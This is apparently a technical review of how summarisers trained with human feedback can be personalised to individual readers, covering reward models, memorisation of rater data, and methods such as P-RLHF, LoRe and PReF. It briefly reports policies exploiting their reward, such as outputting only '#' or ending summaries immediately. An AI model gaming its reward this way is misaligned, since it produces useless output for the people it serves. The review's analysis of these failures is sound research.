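Suppose two sites each train a summariser on their own users' ratings. On a military history site, 90% of users are like Bob, and on a relief organisation's site, 90% are like Alice. With the same probabilities as in the first case, the battle summary wins 82% of comparisons on the military history site and 18% on the relief organisation's. The military history site's policy will almost always write about battles, and the relief organisation's will almost always write about civilians. Most readers on both sites get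 what they want, and so does Alice when she reads the relief organisation's reports.

But the policy has learned about a document's audience, so Alice loses the benefit when she opens an article on the history site. A swap test would show this, because Bob would also get a summary about civilians if he submitted the relief organisation's report. The hint also depends on who rated the summaries. If paid contractors rate whatever documents they receive, their tastes are unrelated to the topic, and the data will not show that readers of military history want battles.

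A request to a general-purpose assistant can give the policy information about the reader, even though nobody designed it as a reader profile. For example, a person who writes in legal language or asks for "just the gist" reveals something about the summary they want.

### A separate policy for each reader

The other exception is to stop pooling ratings. If we train the reward model only on Alice's ratings, and the policy only against that reward model, the reward gap in the first case is 2.2 in favour of the civilian summary, and the policy will write that summary almost every time. It needs no input about the reader because it has only one reader. Some interactive summarisers work this way, adapting to one person during use.

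Park and colleagues describe an algorithm that produces one policy per person, though they warn that fine-tuning a large language model for each individual may be impractical. Training and storing so many models is expensive, and there is usually too little data from each person. The raters in Park and colleagues' test had each made thousands of comparisons, which few ordinary readers would ever do. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, a 2025 study of chatbot responses, reports that reward models trained separately for each user performed poorly because they could not use what other people's answers had in common. A method that did share this information was better than the pooled model even with fewer than ten answers from a new user.

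A compromise is to train one policy for each cluster of similar people, which Park and colleagues also propose. More clusters fit each person better but leave less data for each policy. In the first case, two clusters would be enough to give nearly everyone the summary they prefer. The software would still need some information about who is reading to choose between the two policies when Alice submits an article.

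## Do the raters leave a trace in the trained weights?

A summariser that gets no information about its readers may still retain traces of its raters' preferences, because the reward model learned from their choices. Its weights might reflect the taste of the rater pool as a group, such as a liking for long summaries. They might also hold something about one rater, such as Alice's interest in civilians, that a later request could bring out. There is good evidence that the make-up of the pool matters, although much of what looks like the raters' taste has other causes. The evidence for individual traces is much weaker.

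### The taste of the pool

In the TL;DR work, the raters' preferences partly reflected the researchers' own, because raters had to agree with the researchers often enough to keep the work. After this screening, 10 to 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared set, so that Stiennon and colleagues could measure agreement and show raters where they had differed from others. The team also held office hours and occasional video calls to discuss disagreements. Concision was fifth of the six written criteria, so even a rater who cared most about brevity was supposed to give it fairly little weight.

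The same standard affected the choice of reward model. The team trained three to ten versions from different random starting points and kept the one that best predicted held-out judgements. It used only judgements that raters had made with enough confidence that it expected 80% of them to match its own. Picking up one rater's unusual taste would therefore have done little to help a version get chosen.

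*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examines whose opinions reward models reflect on subjects more divisive than summaries of Reddit posts. Elle gave survey questions to seven openly available reward models, had each model score every possible answer, converted the scores into percentages, and compared them with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. The models matched some groups consistently better than others, and came closest to people from the South with less formal education. The order of the groups was also similar from model to model, with an average rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means the same order. Five teams built these models, so if each model mainly reflected its own raters, we would expect the order to vary more, unless the rater pools were alike.

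One possible common source is pretraining, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text before anyone rates its output. A reward model starts as a copy of such a model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied ten leading reward models built on either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. Models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while those built on Gemma gave them to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". The original language models already differed in the same way.

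Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical preference data. The gap narrowed early in training and then stayed roughly constant, even after 77,000 comparisons. With another dataset, it took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially, and a third family of models, Qwen, still differed from the other two after that many. The TL;DR data contain fewer than 65,000 comparisons, so some of the 2020 reward model's preferences may well have come from its pretraining. But one-word answers about values are very different from judgements of summaries, and the number of comparisons needed could be quite different for summaries.

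To isolate the raters' contribution, we can change the raters and keep everything else the same. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) did this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate chatbot responses to prompts about gender, then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better than those trained on conservatives' ratings, mainly on emotional awareness. The difference was 4.7 points between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings, and 3.4 points on toxicity between those trained on women's and men's.

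These effects are modest, but they suggest that the makeup of a rater pool can affect the trained model. We can infer little from them about any one rater, because agreement on toxicity within each group was only between 0.33 and 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

A model can learn from ratings only about differences that appear in the texts being compared. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the positions that language models took on topics such as immigration and climate change during training. Supervised fine-tuning largely set these positions, and training on a standard preference dataset usually changed them less, although PPO still raised the probability of a supportive answer on climate change by 0.20. Bhatia and colleagues attribute the generally weak effect to the data, in which the preferred and rejected responses often expressed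 nearly the same values. When they built pairs that clearly differed in values, preference training could change the model's positions. Similarly, if both summaries in a pair cover only the battles, the model learns nothing from the choice about Alice's interest in civilians.

### How much can a score transmit?

A reward model trained on pooled ratings fits an average rater who, as *PEBS* (2026) points out, does not correspond to any individual. Information about Alice can reach the policy only if it remains after this averaging and then shows up in the reward model's scores.

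The reward model gives each summary a single score, which doesn't show which phrases affected it. In supervised training, every token of the reference summary is a separate training target.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a rough estimate of this difference in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. A policy-gradient method learns a roughly fixed number of bits from each attempt, however long the text, while supervised learning can learn some from every token. In one of the company's experiments, a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 mathematics problems. At one bit per attempt, the run supplied about 320,000 bits. The model learned as well when the company kept the original weights fixed and trained only a small add-on with three million parameters as it did when all eight billion parameters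 were trained.

One bit per attempt is a reasonable assumption when an answer is either right or wrong. A reward model's score can take many values, so it may carry more than one bit. TL;DR summaries are also only a few dozen tokens long, so reinforcement learning's disadvantage against supervised learning is much smaller than it is for a solution thousands of tokens long.

The raters' choices set a firmer limit on how much the summariser could retain about them. Each of the 64,832 comparisons is a choice between two summaries, so it carries at most one bit about the person who made it, and all of them together carry at most about eight kilobytes. The million summaries that the policy wrote in training could not add to this, because all the information about the raters' choices came through the reward model. The ten most active raters made about 2,300 comparisons each, which carry at most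 about 290 bytes per person, the size of two or three sentences.

That limit is far too low for a detailed record of each rater, but it leaves room for a few preferences. Recording whether Alice prefers civilians to battles, for example, takes roughly one bit.

A single score can also fix specific content in the weights, provided the policy produced that content itself. The policy-gradient step makes the entire sampled text more probable, and the score only has to determine how strongly. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) found that when training happened to reward a model's false answer, later versions of the model generally continued to recall it. Adding a KL penalty lowered the measured memorisation by only 0.52 points on average. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) describes a common view that reinforcement learning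 can only bring out behaviour already present in the original model, and calls the method's success puzzling given the low information rate. If this view is right, ratings could make a summary about civilians more likely only if the policy already wrote such summaries sometimes.

### What experiments on memorisation found

Pappu, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion*, tested directly whether data used to train a reward model reach the policy, in this case a model that completes computer programs. They counted an example as memorised if the model, given the beginning, produced a near-copy of the rest, and a similar model that had never seen the example did not.

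| How the model met the examples | Ordinary program lines memorised | Invented personal file paths reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning on them | 17.6% | 50% |
| Through a reward model trained on them | 0.9% | 0% |

The file paths contained made-up names and imitated private information. The reward model had clearly learned them, since it gave them high scores, yet the policy never produced them. When Pappu and colleagues made the KL penalty very weak, the policy ended up answering every prompt with "#", the symbol that starts a comment in Python code. They suggest that the reward model had learned to associate comments with high scores, because nearly half the lines in its training examples were comments. A broad tendency passed from the reward model to the policy far more easily than any particular example did. A preference for long summaries among a pool of raters could pass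 in the same way.

How much a model memorises also depends on how it is trained. Identity preference optimisation, a relative of DPO, trains the policy directly on comparisons. With this method, a model with two billion parameters memorised 18.2% of the ordinary program lines and one with seven billion memorised 19.5%, but each memorised only 0.6% of the file paths. Text that a model had memorised in supervised fine-tuning often stayed memorised after reinforcement learning.

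Pappu and colleagues found that policies memorised fewer than 1% of the prompts used in reinforcement learning, but more recent work suggests that such counts can be too low. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) examined a model trained with PPO on mathematics questions. Given only the standard text that precedes a user's question, the model sometimes reproduced training questions word for word. Training had raised the probability of some questions from about $10^{-11}$ to $10^{-5}$. In a separate test on supervised data, the study found that comparing strings of characters missed at least 90% of the memorised examples detected by comparing meaning.

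Both studies looked for copied text, which in a summariser would be a Reddit post or a summary. Raters don't write these texts, but choose between two that other people or models wrote. A policy could therefore learn a rater's taste without copying any text, and reproducing a post perfectly would not show that it had retained anything about who judged its summaries.

### A test for a rater's trace

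A better test is whether a reward model predicts its own raters' choices more accurately than those of comparable people who took no part in its training. The documents must be new, so that the model cannot succeed by memorising old judgements. Ideally, both groups would judge the same pairs of summaries, since some comparisons are easier to predict than others.

A simple calculation shows how large a difference to expect. Let $t_i$ be rater $i$'s taste on some scale, such as how much coverage matters compared with brevity. Suppose that tastes vary independently between people with variance $\tau^2$, and that the pooled model learns the average taste, weighted by each rater's share $w_i$ of the judgements. The expected squared gap between the model's taste and a person's is then

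$$\tau^2\Big(1-2w_i+\sum_j w_j^2\Big)\ \text{for rater } i,\qquad \tau^2\Big(1+\sum_j w_j^2\Big)\ \text{for an outsider}$$

A rater's advantage over an outsider is $2w_i\tau^2$, which is proportional to that rater's share of the data. With 20 equally active raters, the gap is $0.95\tau^2$ for a rater and $1.05\tau^2$ for an outsider. With a thousand raters, the two gaps would be almost identical.

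*LoRe* (2025), which proposes a method for personalising reward models, includes a small version of this test on summaries. It divides 40 TL;DR raters into two groups of 20, trains a pooled reward model on one group, and reports its accuracy on new comparisons from both groups. It does the same with PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations rated by the people who held them.

| Reward model | Its own raters | Unseen raters |
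|---|---|---|
| TL;DR, existing model without further training | 56.3% | 57.3% |
| TL;DR, pooled, 100 comparisons per rater | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| TL;DR, pooled, 150 comparisons per rater | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| PRISM, existing model without further training | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| PRISM, pooled | 64.0% | 61.0% |

The unseen TL;DR raters were slightly easier to predict even before training. If we correct for this, the raters whose ratings trained the model have an advantage of 1.0 point with 100 comparisons each and none with 150. Results varied by more than a point between repeated runs, so there is no sign of a trace. On PRISM the corrected advantage is 1.5 points, but the training group had 643 people, too many for one person's taste to move the average much. The advantage more likely arose because people returned to the same topics in their conversations.

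The test was weak because it used at most 3,000 comparisons for training and adjusted only one final layer on top of a fixed network. Stiennon and colleagues trained the whole network on about twenty times as many comparisons. The raters' choices probably did reflect individual preferences that a model could learn, because the personalised model in *LoRe* predicted the same training raters' choices with 65.0% and 66.2% accuracy.

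Research on privacy suggests a more direct test for one person. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) aims to protect everything a person contributed, rather than each judgement separately. This kind of guarantee requires that changing all of Alice's judgements has almost no effect on the probability of producing any particular trained model. We could therefore look for a trace by training a summariser twice, with and without her judgements, and asking her to compare the two models' summaries of new articles. Nobody seems to have published this experiment with a summarising policy. Existing audits of preference data, such as the one in *Exposing Privacy Gaps* (2024), try to determine whether a model was trained on a given comparison, which would not show whether it had learned the taste of the person who made it.

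### Storing a preference and retrieving it

Even if the experiment found a trace of Alice's judgements in the weights, the trace would not tailor summaries to her, because the policy receives only the article. If her judgements had made the policy slightly more likely to write about civilians, Bob's summaries would change in the same way. If the policy had instead memorised a summary she liked, anyone who submitted the same article would be likely to get that summary.

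To retrieve a preference for the right person, a model needs a cue that training has linked to that preference. *Extracting alignment data in open models* shows such a link. The text that marks the start of a user's question appears only in the later stages of training, and prompting a model with it makes the output more like the data from those stages. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) tries to extract the email addresses of employees of Enron, a former energy company. Its targeted prompts each contain the employee's name, which can work as a cue if the name and the address appeared together in the training text. As the title states, reinforcement learning on harmless facts made the model leak more of the private data it had already memorised. Later training can thus make a stored fact easier to retrieve without storing it again.

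The TL;DR raters' codes were never part of the input. So even if Alice's judgements had left a trace in the weights, typing her code above an article would not make the summariser follow her preference.

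## How can the reward model and the policy be told who is reading?

To make use of the raters' codes, or of anything else known about a reader, a developer has to add an input to the equations. This input, the reader profile, can be an identity code, a learned vector, a written description or a record of past choices. A model that receives it is reader-conditioned. If $u$ stands for the profile, the reward becomes $r_\theta(x,y,u)$, the policy becomes $\pi_\phi(y\mid x,u)$, and the formula for the best policy becomes

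$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x,u)=\frac{1}{Z(x,u)}\;\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)\;\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_\theta(x,y,u)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Alice and Bob can now get different summaries of the same article. The difficulty is obtaining a useful $u$ from the little that most readers reveal, and getting it to both the policy and the reward model. None of the methods below is specific to summarisation, and researchers have tried only some of them on it.

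### A vector that the policy reads

A language model first turns each token of its input into a vector. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* presents a method called P-RLHF. In the main experiments, the method learns ten extra vectors for each reader and places them in front of the article's vectors, as though Alice's requests all began with the same ten invented words. Training adjusts her vectors until the policy's output fits her choices.

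The vectors for reader $i$ are $e_i=e_0+o_i$, where $e_0$ is common to everyone and $o_i$ is a personal offset. In a second version, each reader's vectors are a weighted mixture of a few shared sets of vectors, so the system learns only a handful of weights per person.

P-RLHF trains the policy directly on comparisons, as DPO does. Let $m_u$ be the policy's margin in favour of the summary that the rater chose,

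$$m_u=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x,u)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

and let $m_0$ be the same margin when the policy receives only the common vectors $e_0$. The loss is

$$L=-\,\mathbb{E}\,\big(\alpha\log\sigma(m_u)+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m_0)\big)$$

The first term trains the policy to match Alice's choices when it has her vectors. The second trains it to match everybody's choices when it has no information about who is reading. The coefficient $\alpha$, usually 0.5 in the experiments, sets the balance between the two terms. Training adjusts the policy, the common vectors and the offsets together.

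A new reader has no offset, so the policy uses $e_0$ and behaves much like one trained on pooled comparisons. Giving her an offset would require further training on her choices.

The same vectors can go into a reward model instead.

### Personal weights on shared features

Park and colleagues keep the profile inside the reward model. Their reward for rater $i$ is

$$r_i(x,y)=v_i\cdot\psi(x,y)$$

where $\psi$ converts a document and its summary into $k$ features, and $v_i$ holds the rater's weight for each feature. Training fits $\psi$ to everyone's comparisons and each $v_i$ to one person's.

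Sharing features across raters helps because it reduces the number of parameters. Suppose a language model represents a summary with 4,096 numbers, there are 40 raters, and ten features are enough. Forty separate reward models, each with one weight per number, need 163,840 weights. If $\psi$ is a linear map, the shared version needs 40,960 weights for the features and ten more per rater, or 41,360 in all. Each additional rater adds ten weights instead of 4,096.

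Park and colleagues prove a bound on how far a policy trained this way can fall short of the best one for a given person. One part of the bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, whoever made them. The other part shrinks only with that person's own comparisons, but its size depends mainly on the small number $k$. The proof assumes that the raters are diverse enough that their weights cover all $k$ directions. This matters for Alice because, if no rater cared whether a summary mentioned civilians, nothing in training would lead the shared features to represent it.

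For a new reader, the algorithm freezes the features and fits only the $k$ weights. It then trains a policy against the resulting reward. The policy has no extra input, so the software must run the right policy for each person. The clustered version replaces the personal weights with a small number of weight vectors and assigns each rater to the one that best explains their choices, so it needs only one policy per cluster.

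### Mixing base rewards

Two methods from 2025 treat each reader's reward as a mixture of $J$ base rewards that all readers share:

$$r_i(x,y)=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\lambda_{ij}\,r_j(x,y)$$

PReF, the method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, uses the same algebra as Park and colleagues' model, with base rewards in place of features. The paper is mainly about finding a new reader's weights from very few answers.

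Suppose there are two base rewards, one for how far a summary focuses on civilians instead of battles and one for brevity. Alice and Bob are each asked to choose between two summaries ten times. In five of the pairs, the summaries differ by one point in civilian focus and are equally brief. In the other five, they differ by one point in brevity and have the same focus. If Alice picks the civilian summary four times out of five, the Bradley-Terry formula fits her choices best when $\sigma(\lambda)=0.8$, where $\lambda$ is her weight on civilian focus, so $\lambda=\log 4=1.39$. Her weight on brevity and both of Bob's weights are calculated in the same way.

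We can then predict how each reader would choose between a long summary about civilians and a short one about battles, a choice neither has faced. The long one scores two points higher for civilian focus and one point lower for brevity.

| | Picks civilian focus | Picks the shorter summary | Weight on civilian focus | Weight on brevity | Chance of picking the long civilian summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
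| Alice | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1.39 | 0.41 | 91% |
| Bob | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | −1.39 | 1.39 | 2% |
| Both pooled | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0 | 0.85 | 30% |

The pooled model expects both of them to choose the short summary about battles, and is wrong about Alice.

Her weights are still very uncertain, with standard errors of about 1.1 for civilian focus and 0.9 for brevity. If she had picked the civilian summary three times instead of four, the prediction would have been 60% instead of 91%. If she had picked it all five times, the best-fitting weight would have been infinite. PReF avoids this by penalising large weights. With a penalty of half the squared weight, picking it all five times gives a weight of 1.2.

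After each answer, PReF also selects the next question by finding the pair of responses for which the person's preference is most uncertain under the current estimate. In the example, Alice's next question would be about civilian focus, since that is her less certain weight. If no suitable pair exists, the system can generate one. The PReF study reports that 10 to 20 questions are enough to determine a person's weights.

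The base rewards come from a mostly empty table with one row per rater and one column per pair of responses. A standard matrix decomposition gives a first guess at the base rewards and weights, and training then refines both. The solution isn't unique, because different sets of base rewards, with the weights changed to match, make identical predictions. A learned base reward may therefore not correspond to an easily named quality such as brevity.

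*LoRe* uses the same sum but requires each reader's weights to be non-negative and to add up to one. Bob's weight of −1.39 would break this rule, so the system would need another base reward that favours battles. For a new reader, *LoRe* keeps the base rewards fixed and fits the weights to whatever choices by that reader are available.

To get the profile to the policy, PReF steers a language model while it writes, without changing its weights. *LoRe* proposes a different route, which is to train one policy for each base reward and mix them. The formula for the best policy shows why this can work. If $\pi_j$ is the best policy for base reward $j$ alone, then $\exp(r_j/\beta)$ is proportional to $\pi_j/\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. Substituting this into the formula for reader $i$, whose weights add up to one, gives

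$$\pi^{*}(y\mid x,i)\;\propto\;\prod_{j}\pi_j(y\mid x)^{\lambda_{ij}}$$

Suppose one policy writes the civilian summary 90% of the time and another writes it 10% of the time. A reader whose weights are 0.8 for the first policy and 0.2 for the second should get that summary with odds of $9^{0.8}\times 9^{-0.2}=3.7$ to 1, or 79% of the time. A few policies could serve any number of readers this way. But the mixture is exact only for whole summaries, so a model that writes one token at a time can only approximate it.

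### A profile inferred from past choices

All the methods so far have to fit something for each new reader. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* trains a second network, an encoder, to do this in one step. The encoder takes a few of Alice's past comparisons and outputs a probability distribution over a vector $z$, the hidden variable that represents her taste. The reward model then scores texts with $r_\theta(x,y,z)$.

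If $D_u$ is the set of earlier choices and $q(z\mid D_u)$ is the encoder's output, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w,z)-r_\theta(x,y_l,z)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term improves the prediction of another choice by the same person. The second keeps the encoder's output close to a fixed distribution $p(z)$, but Kim and Kim found that a model can also satisfy this term by ignoring the reader's choices. The method needs no names or demographic data, only a record of which comparisons came from the same person.

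The policy takes $z$ as an input. During training, the developer draws values of $z$ from $p(z)$, and the policy learns to earn a high reward for each. When Alice arrives, the encoder estimates her $z$ from her answers and passes it to the policy, so neither network needs more training.

Comparisons only weakly determine the scale of the rewards, and the learned rewards were much larger for some values of $z$ than for others, which made it harder to train one policy for many readers. The solution is to replace the raw reward with the average probability that this reader would prefer the text to others in the data. This is in effect a Borda count for one person, and it always lies between 0 and 1.

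The encoder also outputs a measure of its uncertainty, which can help choose which questions to ask, as in PReF. In a simulated navigation task, choosing questions this way gave the same performance as asking random ones, with half as many answers.

### A profile in words

The simplest profile is a description such as "follows the situation of civilians, prefers short summaries". P-RLHF can give the policy such a description as ordinary text, in addition to its learned vectors, which are supposed to capture whatever the reader left out. The description also helps with new readers, because the policy can combine it with the common vectors before those readers have rated anything.

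Readers may not know how to describe their own taste, so it would be useful to have a model write the description. PLUS, a system presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, trains a model to do so by reinforcement learning. The policy gradient applies with little change. The writer produces a profile $s$ from Alice's record, and a suitable reward for it is

$$R(s)=\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w,s)-r_\theta(x,y_l,s)\big)$$

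which is high if the profile helps the reward model predict a choice she actually made. If a profile raises the predicted probability of her choice from 50% to 80%, its reward rises from −0.69 to −0.22, and the update makes profiles of that kind more likely.

P-GenRM, from the same conference, is a reward model that reasons about the reader before scoring a text. It could infer that a person who follows civilian suffering would want a casualty figure in the summary, even if none of her earlier choices involved one. Using it in reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, because it must reason separately about every sampled summary, and Stiennon and colleagues' training run sampled a million. As with any reader-conditioned reward model, the policy must receive the profile too.

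### How much do the TL;DR raters' codes help?

Two of these studies tested their methods on the actual judgements of the people who rated TL;DR summaries.

Park and colleagues had by far the most data per person. Each of their five raters supplied 5,373 training comparisons, which would take about ninety hours even at one a minute. They tested on another 1,238 comparisons per rater. They started from two language models, GPT-J (six billion parameters) and Llama 3 (eight billion), and ran each method three times.

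With Llama 3, the personal and clustered reward models were more accurate than the pooled one, with p-values below 0.006. Park and colleagues present the accuracies in a chart and don't discuss their size, so the test gives stronger evidence that knowing the rater helps than of how much it helps. There were only five raters, so it is also hard to know how far the result extends to other people.

Park and colleagues found that personal weights worked better when they trained the top 30% of the network's layers along with a final layer than when they kept the language model fixed and trained only the final layer. The features of a model trained to write summaries were apparently not enough to tell the five raters' tastes apart.

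*LoRe* gives exact figures and uses far fewer judgements per person. Its 40 raters had made about 4,000 comparisons each on average, but it samples only 100 or 150 from each of the 20 raters in the training group. It treats the other 20 as new readers and fits each one's profile from 50 comparisons. The table shows the percentage of new comparisons that each reward model predicted correctly. PAL, a method not described above, represents a reader as a point in a space of texts and predicts that they will prefer texts close to that point.

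| Reward model | Training raters, 100 judgements each | Training raters, 150 judgements each | New raters, after training on 100 per rater | New raters, after training on 150 per rater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 60.0 | 63.2 | 60.0 | 64.3 |
| Variational preference learning | 63.6 | 63.4 | 62.1 | 62.7 |
| PAL | 64.1 | 64.4 | 64.9 | 63.8 |
| *LoRe* | 65.0 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.7 |

For the raters in the training group, *LoRe* improved prediction accuracy over the pooled model by 5.0 percentage points with 100 judgements each and by 3.0 points with 150. The gain is probably real, because it exceeds the variation between repeated runs, but it is small.

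The gain from personalisation also shrank as the data grew. The extra 50 judgements per rater, a thousand in total, improved the pooled model by 3.2 points, about as much as personalisation did, so the pooled model may simply have been short of data. *LoRe* doesn't report results with thousands of judgements per rater, where Park and colleagues still found an advantage for personalisation.

For the new raters, the gain was 6.2 points and then 2.4. The comparison favours *LoRe* because it learned from 50 judgements by each new rater, which the pooled model did not receive. Variational preference learning also had information about the new raters, but with the larger training set it did slightly worse than the pooled model.

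Stiennon and colleagues' pooled reward model, trained on far more comparisons, agreed with raters 62 to 70% of the time. It was tested on different comparisons from *LoRe*, so we can't rank the two. But these results don't suggest that personalising a model with 150 judgements from each rater works better than training it on a large pooled dataset.

Small gains are what we would expect from contractors who had all learned the same standard.

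Neither study had real raters judge summaries written for them. *LoRe* measures only how well the reward model predicts raters' choices, because the raters in an old dataset are no longer available to judge new text. Better prediction doesn't necessarily lead to better summaries. Park and colleagues print summaries from trained policies, but those policies maximise combinations of separate rewards for accuracy, coverage and coherence, and are not trained for any particular rater.

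### Larger gains with simulated readers

The P-RLHF experiment on TL;DR differs from the previous two tests because it simulates the raters' preferences. It uses the real codes of the ten most active raters, who had made about 2,300 training comparisons each, but replaces their choices. It assigns seven of them a preference for the longer summary in every pair, and the other three a preference for the shorter one.

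| Method | All ten raters | Seven who "prefer" long summaries | Three who "prefer" short summaries | Raters not in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO | 58.9% | 74.8% | 25.1% | 55.4% |
| P-RLHF, personal vectors | 91.0% | 89.3% | 94.4% | 55.3% |

The gain of 32 points is about ten times what *LoRe* found with real choices and 150 judgements per rater. Simulated raters never change their minds, and length is easy for a model to detect. The experiment does show that the method can store a simple preference and retrieve it for the right person. This takes little storage, since one vector per rater instead of ten still gave 88.8%. There was no gain for raters outside the training group, who received only the common vectors.

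The clustered version did poorly with two clusters, although two should have been enough for two opposite preferences. Overall accuracy was only 72.8%, and accuracy for the three raters who preferred short summaries was near chance. With five clusters, overall accuracy was 91.1%. Training may therefore fail to sort people correctly even when there are enough clusters.

This study also examined what the policy wrote for 50 posts. It wrote summaries for the seven raters but ended its output immediately for the other three, although the training data contained no empty summaries. An empty summary is mathematically optimal if the shorter text always wins. The policy clearly used the profile, but no reader who likes short summaries wants an empty one. Comparisons between two reasonable summaries teach a model whether a reader prefers shorter or longer text, but may not teach it how long a summary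 should be.

Variational preference learning did well on simulated readers too. In one test, one simulated user always chose the more helpful of two chatbot answers and another always chose the more honest one. The test left out pairs on which the two agreed, so a pooled model could hardly do better than chance. The pooled model predicted 49.8% of choices correctly, against 74.8% for the reader-conditioned model, which was based on the small language model GPT-2. With four simulated users, who sometimes agreed, the figures were 53.5% and 61.5%. The policies that received $z$ controlled simulated robots and navigated mazes, so these experiments don't show whether a language model would use $z$.

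*LoRe* ran its own test on simulated readers, with 1,000 in the training group and 45 judgements from each. When the readers' tastes were very diverse, accuracy rose from 86.3% with the pooled model to 94.3% with *LoRe*. When their tastes were more alike, it rose from 93.2% to 96.0%. The test strongly favoured the method, because each simulated reader's taste was a weighted sum of ten existing reward models, which is exactly the form that *LoRe* assumes.

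P-RLHF's second experiment used six preferences simulated by the language model GPT-4, such as a liking for concise answers or for unfriendly ones, with more than 8,000 comparisons for each. GPT-4, which also acted as judge, preferred the personalised policy's answers to those of pooled DPO in 91% of cases on average. It also preferred them 70% of the time to answers from the starting model with the preference written into its prompt. This second comparison can't show whether a learned vector works better than a written profile, because the personalised policy had also had preference training and the starting model hadn't.

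### Tests with chatbot users

The PRISM conversations are closer to ordinary use than the TL;DR data. The users came from 75 countries and had not learned a common standard. Here *LoRe* predicted 71.0% of choices correctly for both training users and new ones, while the pooled model predicted 64.0% for training users and 61.0% for new ones. These gains of 7 and 10 points are larger than those on TL;DR, although *LoRe* had only about four training examples per user. This fits the idea that the contractors' training had suppressed differences of taste, but conversations also differ from summaries in many other ways.

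GPT-4o judged P-RLHF's new responses for PRISM users by playing the role of each user, based on that person's description and feedback. The three versions of P-RLHF won between 62% and 66% of comparisons with a DPO policy that had the same written descriptions but no learned vectors. A tie counted as a win for both sides, which inflates these figures. The test also covered only 76 responses for 20 users. Ten of these users were new, so P-RLHF had no personal vectors for them, and any improvement in their responses must have come from something else. A larger test on 70 users, in which P-RLHF had learned vectors but no descriptions, gave a similar win rate of 65%.

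In the PReF study, real people preferred its personalised responses to GPT-4o's default responses in 67% of comparisons. This is the only result among these methods in which people judged text that a system had adapted to them. The default responses used no information about the user, so some of the gain could come from qualities that almost everyone likes. Giving each person a response adapted to somebody else would show how much.

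## Does a policy that is told who is reading make use of it?

For Alice's profile to change her summary, the reward model has to learn from it how her taste differs from Bob's, and the policy has to learn to write differently for each of them. Researchers have found failures at both steps. A reward model can learn to ignore the profile, and even when it predicts each reader's choices well, the policy trained on it can still write almost the same text for everyone. Some policies do respond strongly to the profile, but in ways that few readers would want. Most of the evidence comes from chatbot answers and simulated users, so it is uncertain how far it applies to summaries.

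### How a reward model comes to ignore the reader

Variational preference learning uses an encoder to infer a vector $z$ from a reader's earlier choices, then gives $z$ to the reward model. Kim and Kim found that the reward model often stops using $z$ during training. This is known as posterior collapse, because the posterior, which is the distribution of $z$ that the encoder infers, becomes the same for everyone. The reward model then predicts the same preferences for every reader.

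The KL penalty in the training objective is zero if the encoder produces the same fixed distribution for every reader, so an informative $z$ is worthwhile only if it improves predictions enough to outweigh the penalty it adds.

In the earlier example, 60% of raters are like Bob and 40% are like Alice. The best pooled model gives the raters' choices an average log-probability of −0.68. A model that is told which kind of rater is choosing achieves −0.33, an improvement of about 0.35. But an encoder that fully separates the two kinds of rater has a KL penalty of at least 0.67. If the full penalty applies to every predicted choice, it outweighs the improvement, so the best solution is to ignore the rater. Separating the two kinds becomes worthwhile if the developer multiplies the penalty by 0.1.

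Kim and Kim multiplied the penalty by 0.00003 or less, so it can hardly be the main reason for the collapse they observed. They suggest two other reasons. The first is that $z$ may be unreliable early in training, because people's choices are noisy and long texts are hard to compress into one vector, so the reward model learns to ignore it. The second is that the reward model also receives the whole question and answer, which is enough to predict many choices without information about who made them.

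### Inverting every choice

To test whether $z$ contained anything about a reader, Kim and Kim reversed every choice in each reader's record, so that the rejected text became the preferred one, and ran the encoder on the original and reversed records. For each, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu$ and a variance for every component of $z$. If it has captured the reader's taste, the two outputs should differ.

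The first swap test used descriptions of four pets. All the simulated users liked birds best and rabbits least, but one type preferred dogs to cats and the other the reverse. With a three-billion-parameter language model, reversing a user's choices reversed the sign of the mean and left the variance about the same. With an eight-billion-parameter model, the outputs for a user and the invented opposite became identical during training. The larger model's collapse fits the explanation that a more capable reward model has less need of $z$.

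They also replaced $z$ with random noise. In collapsed runs, this barely changed the probability that the reward model gave to the user's actual choices.

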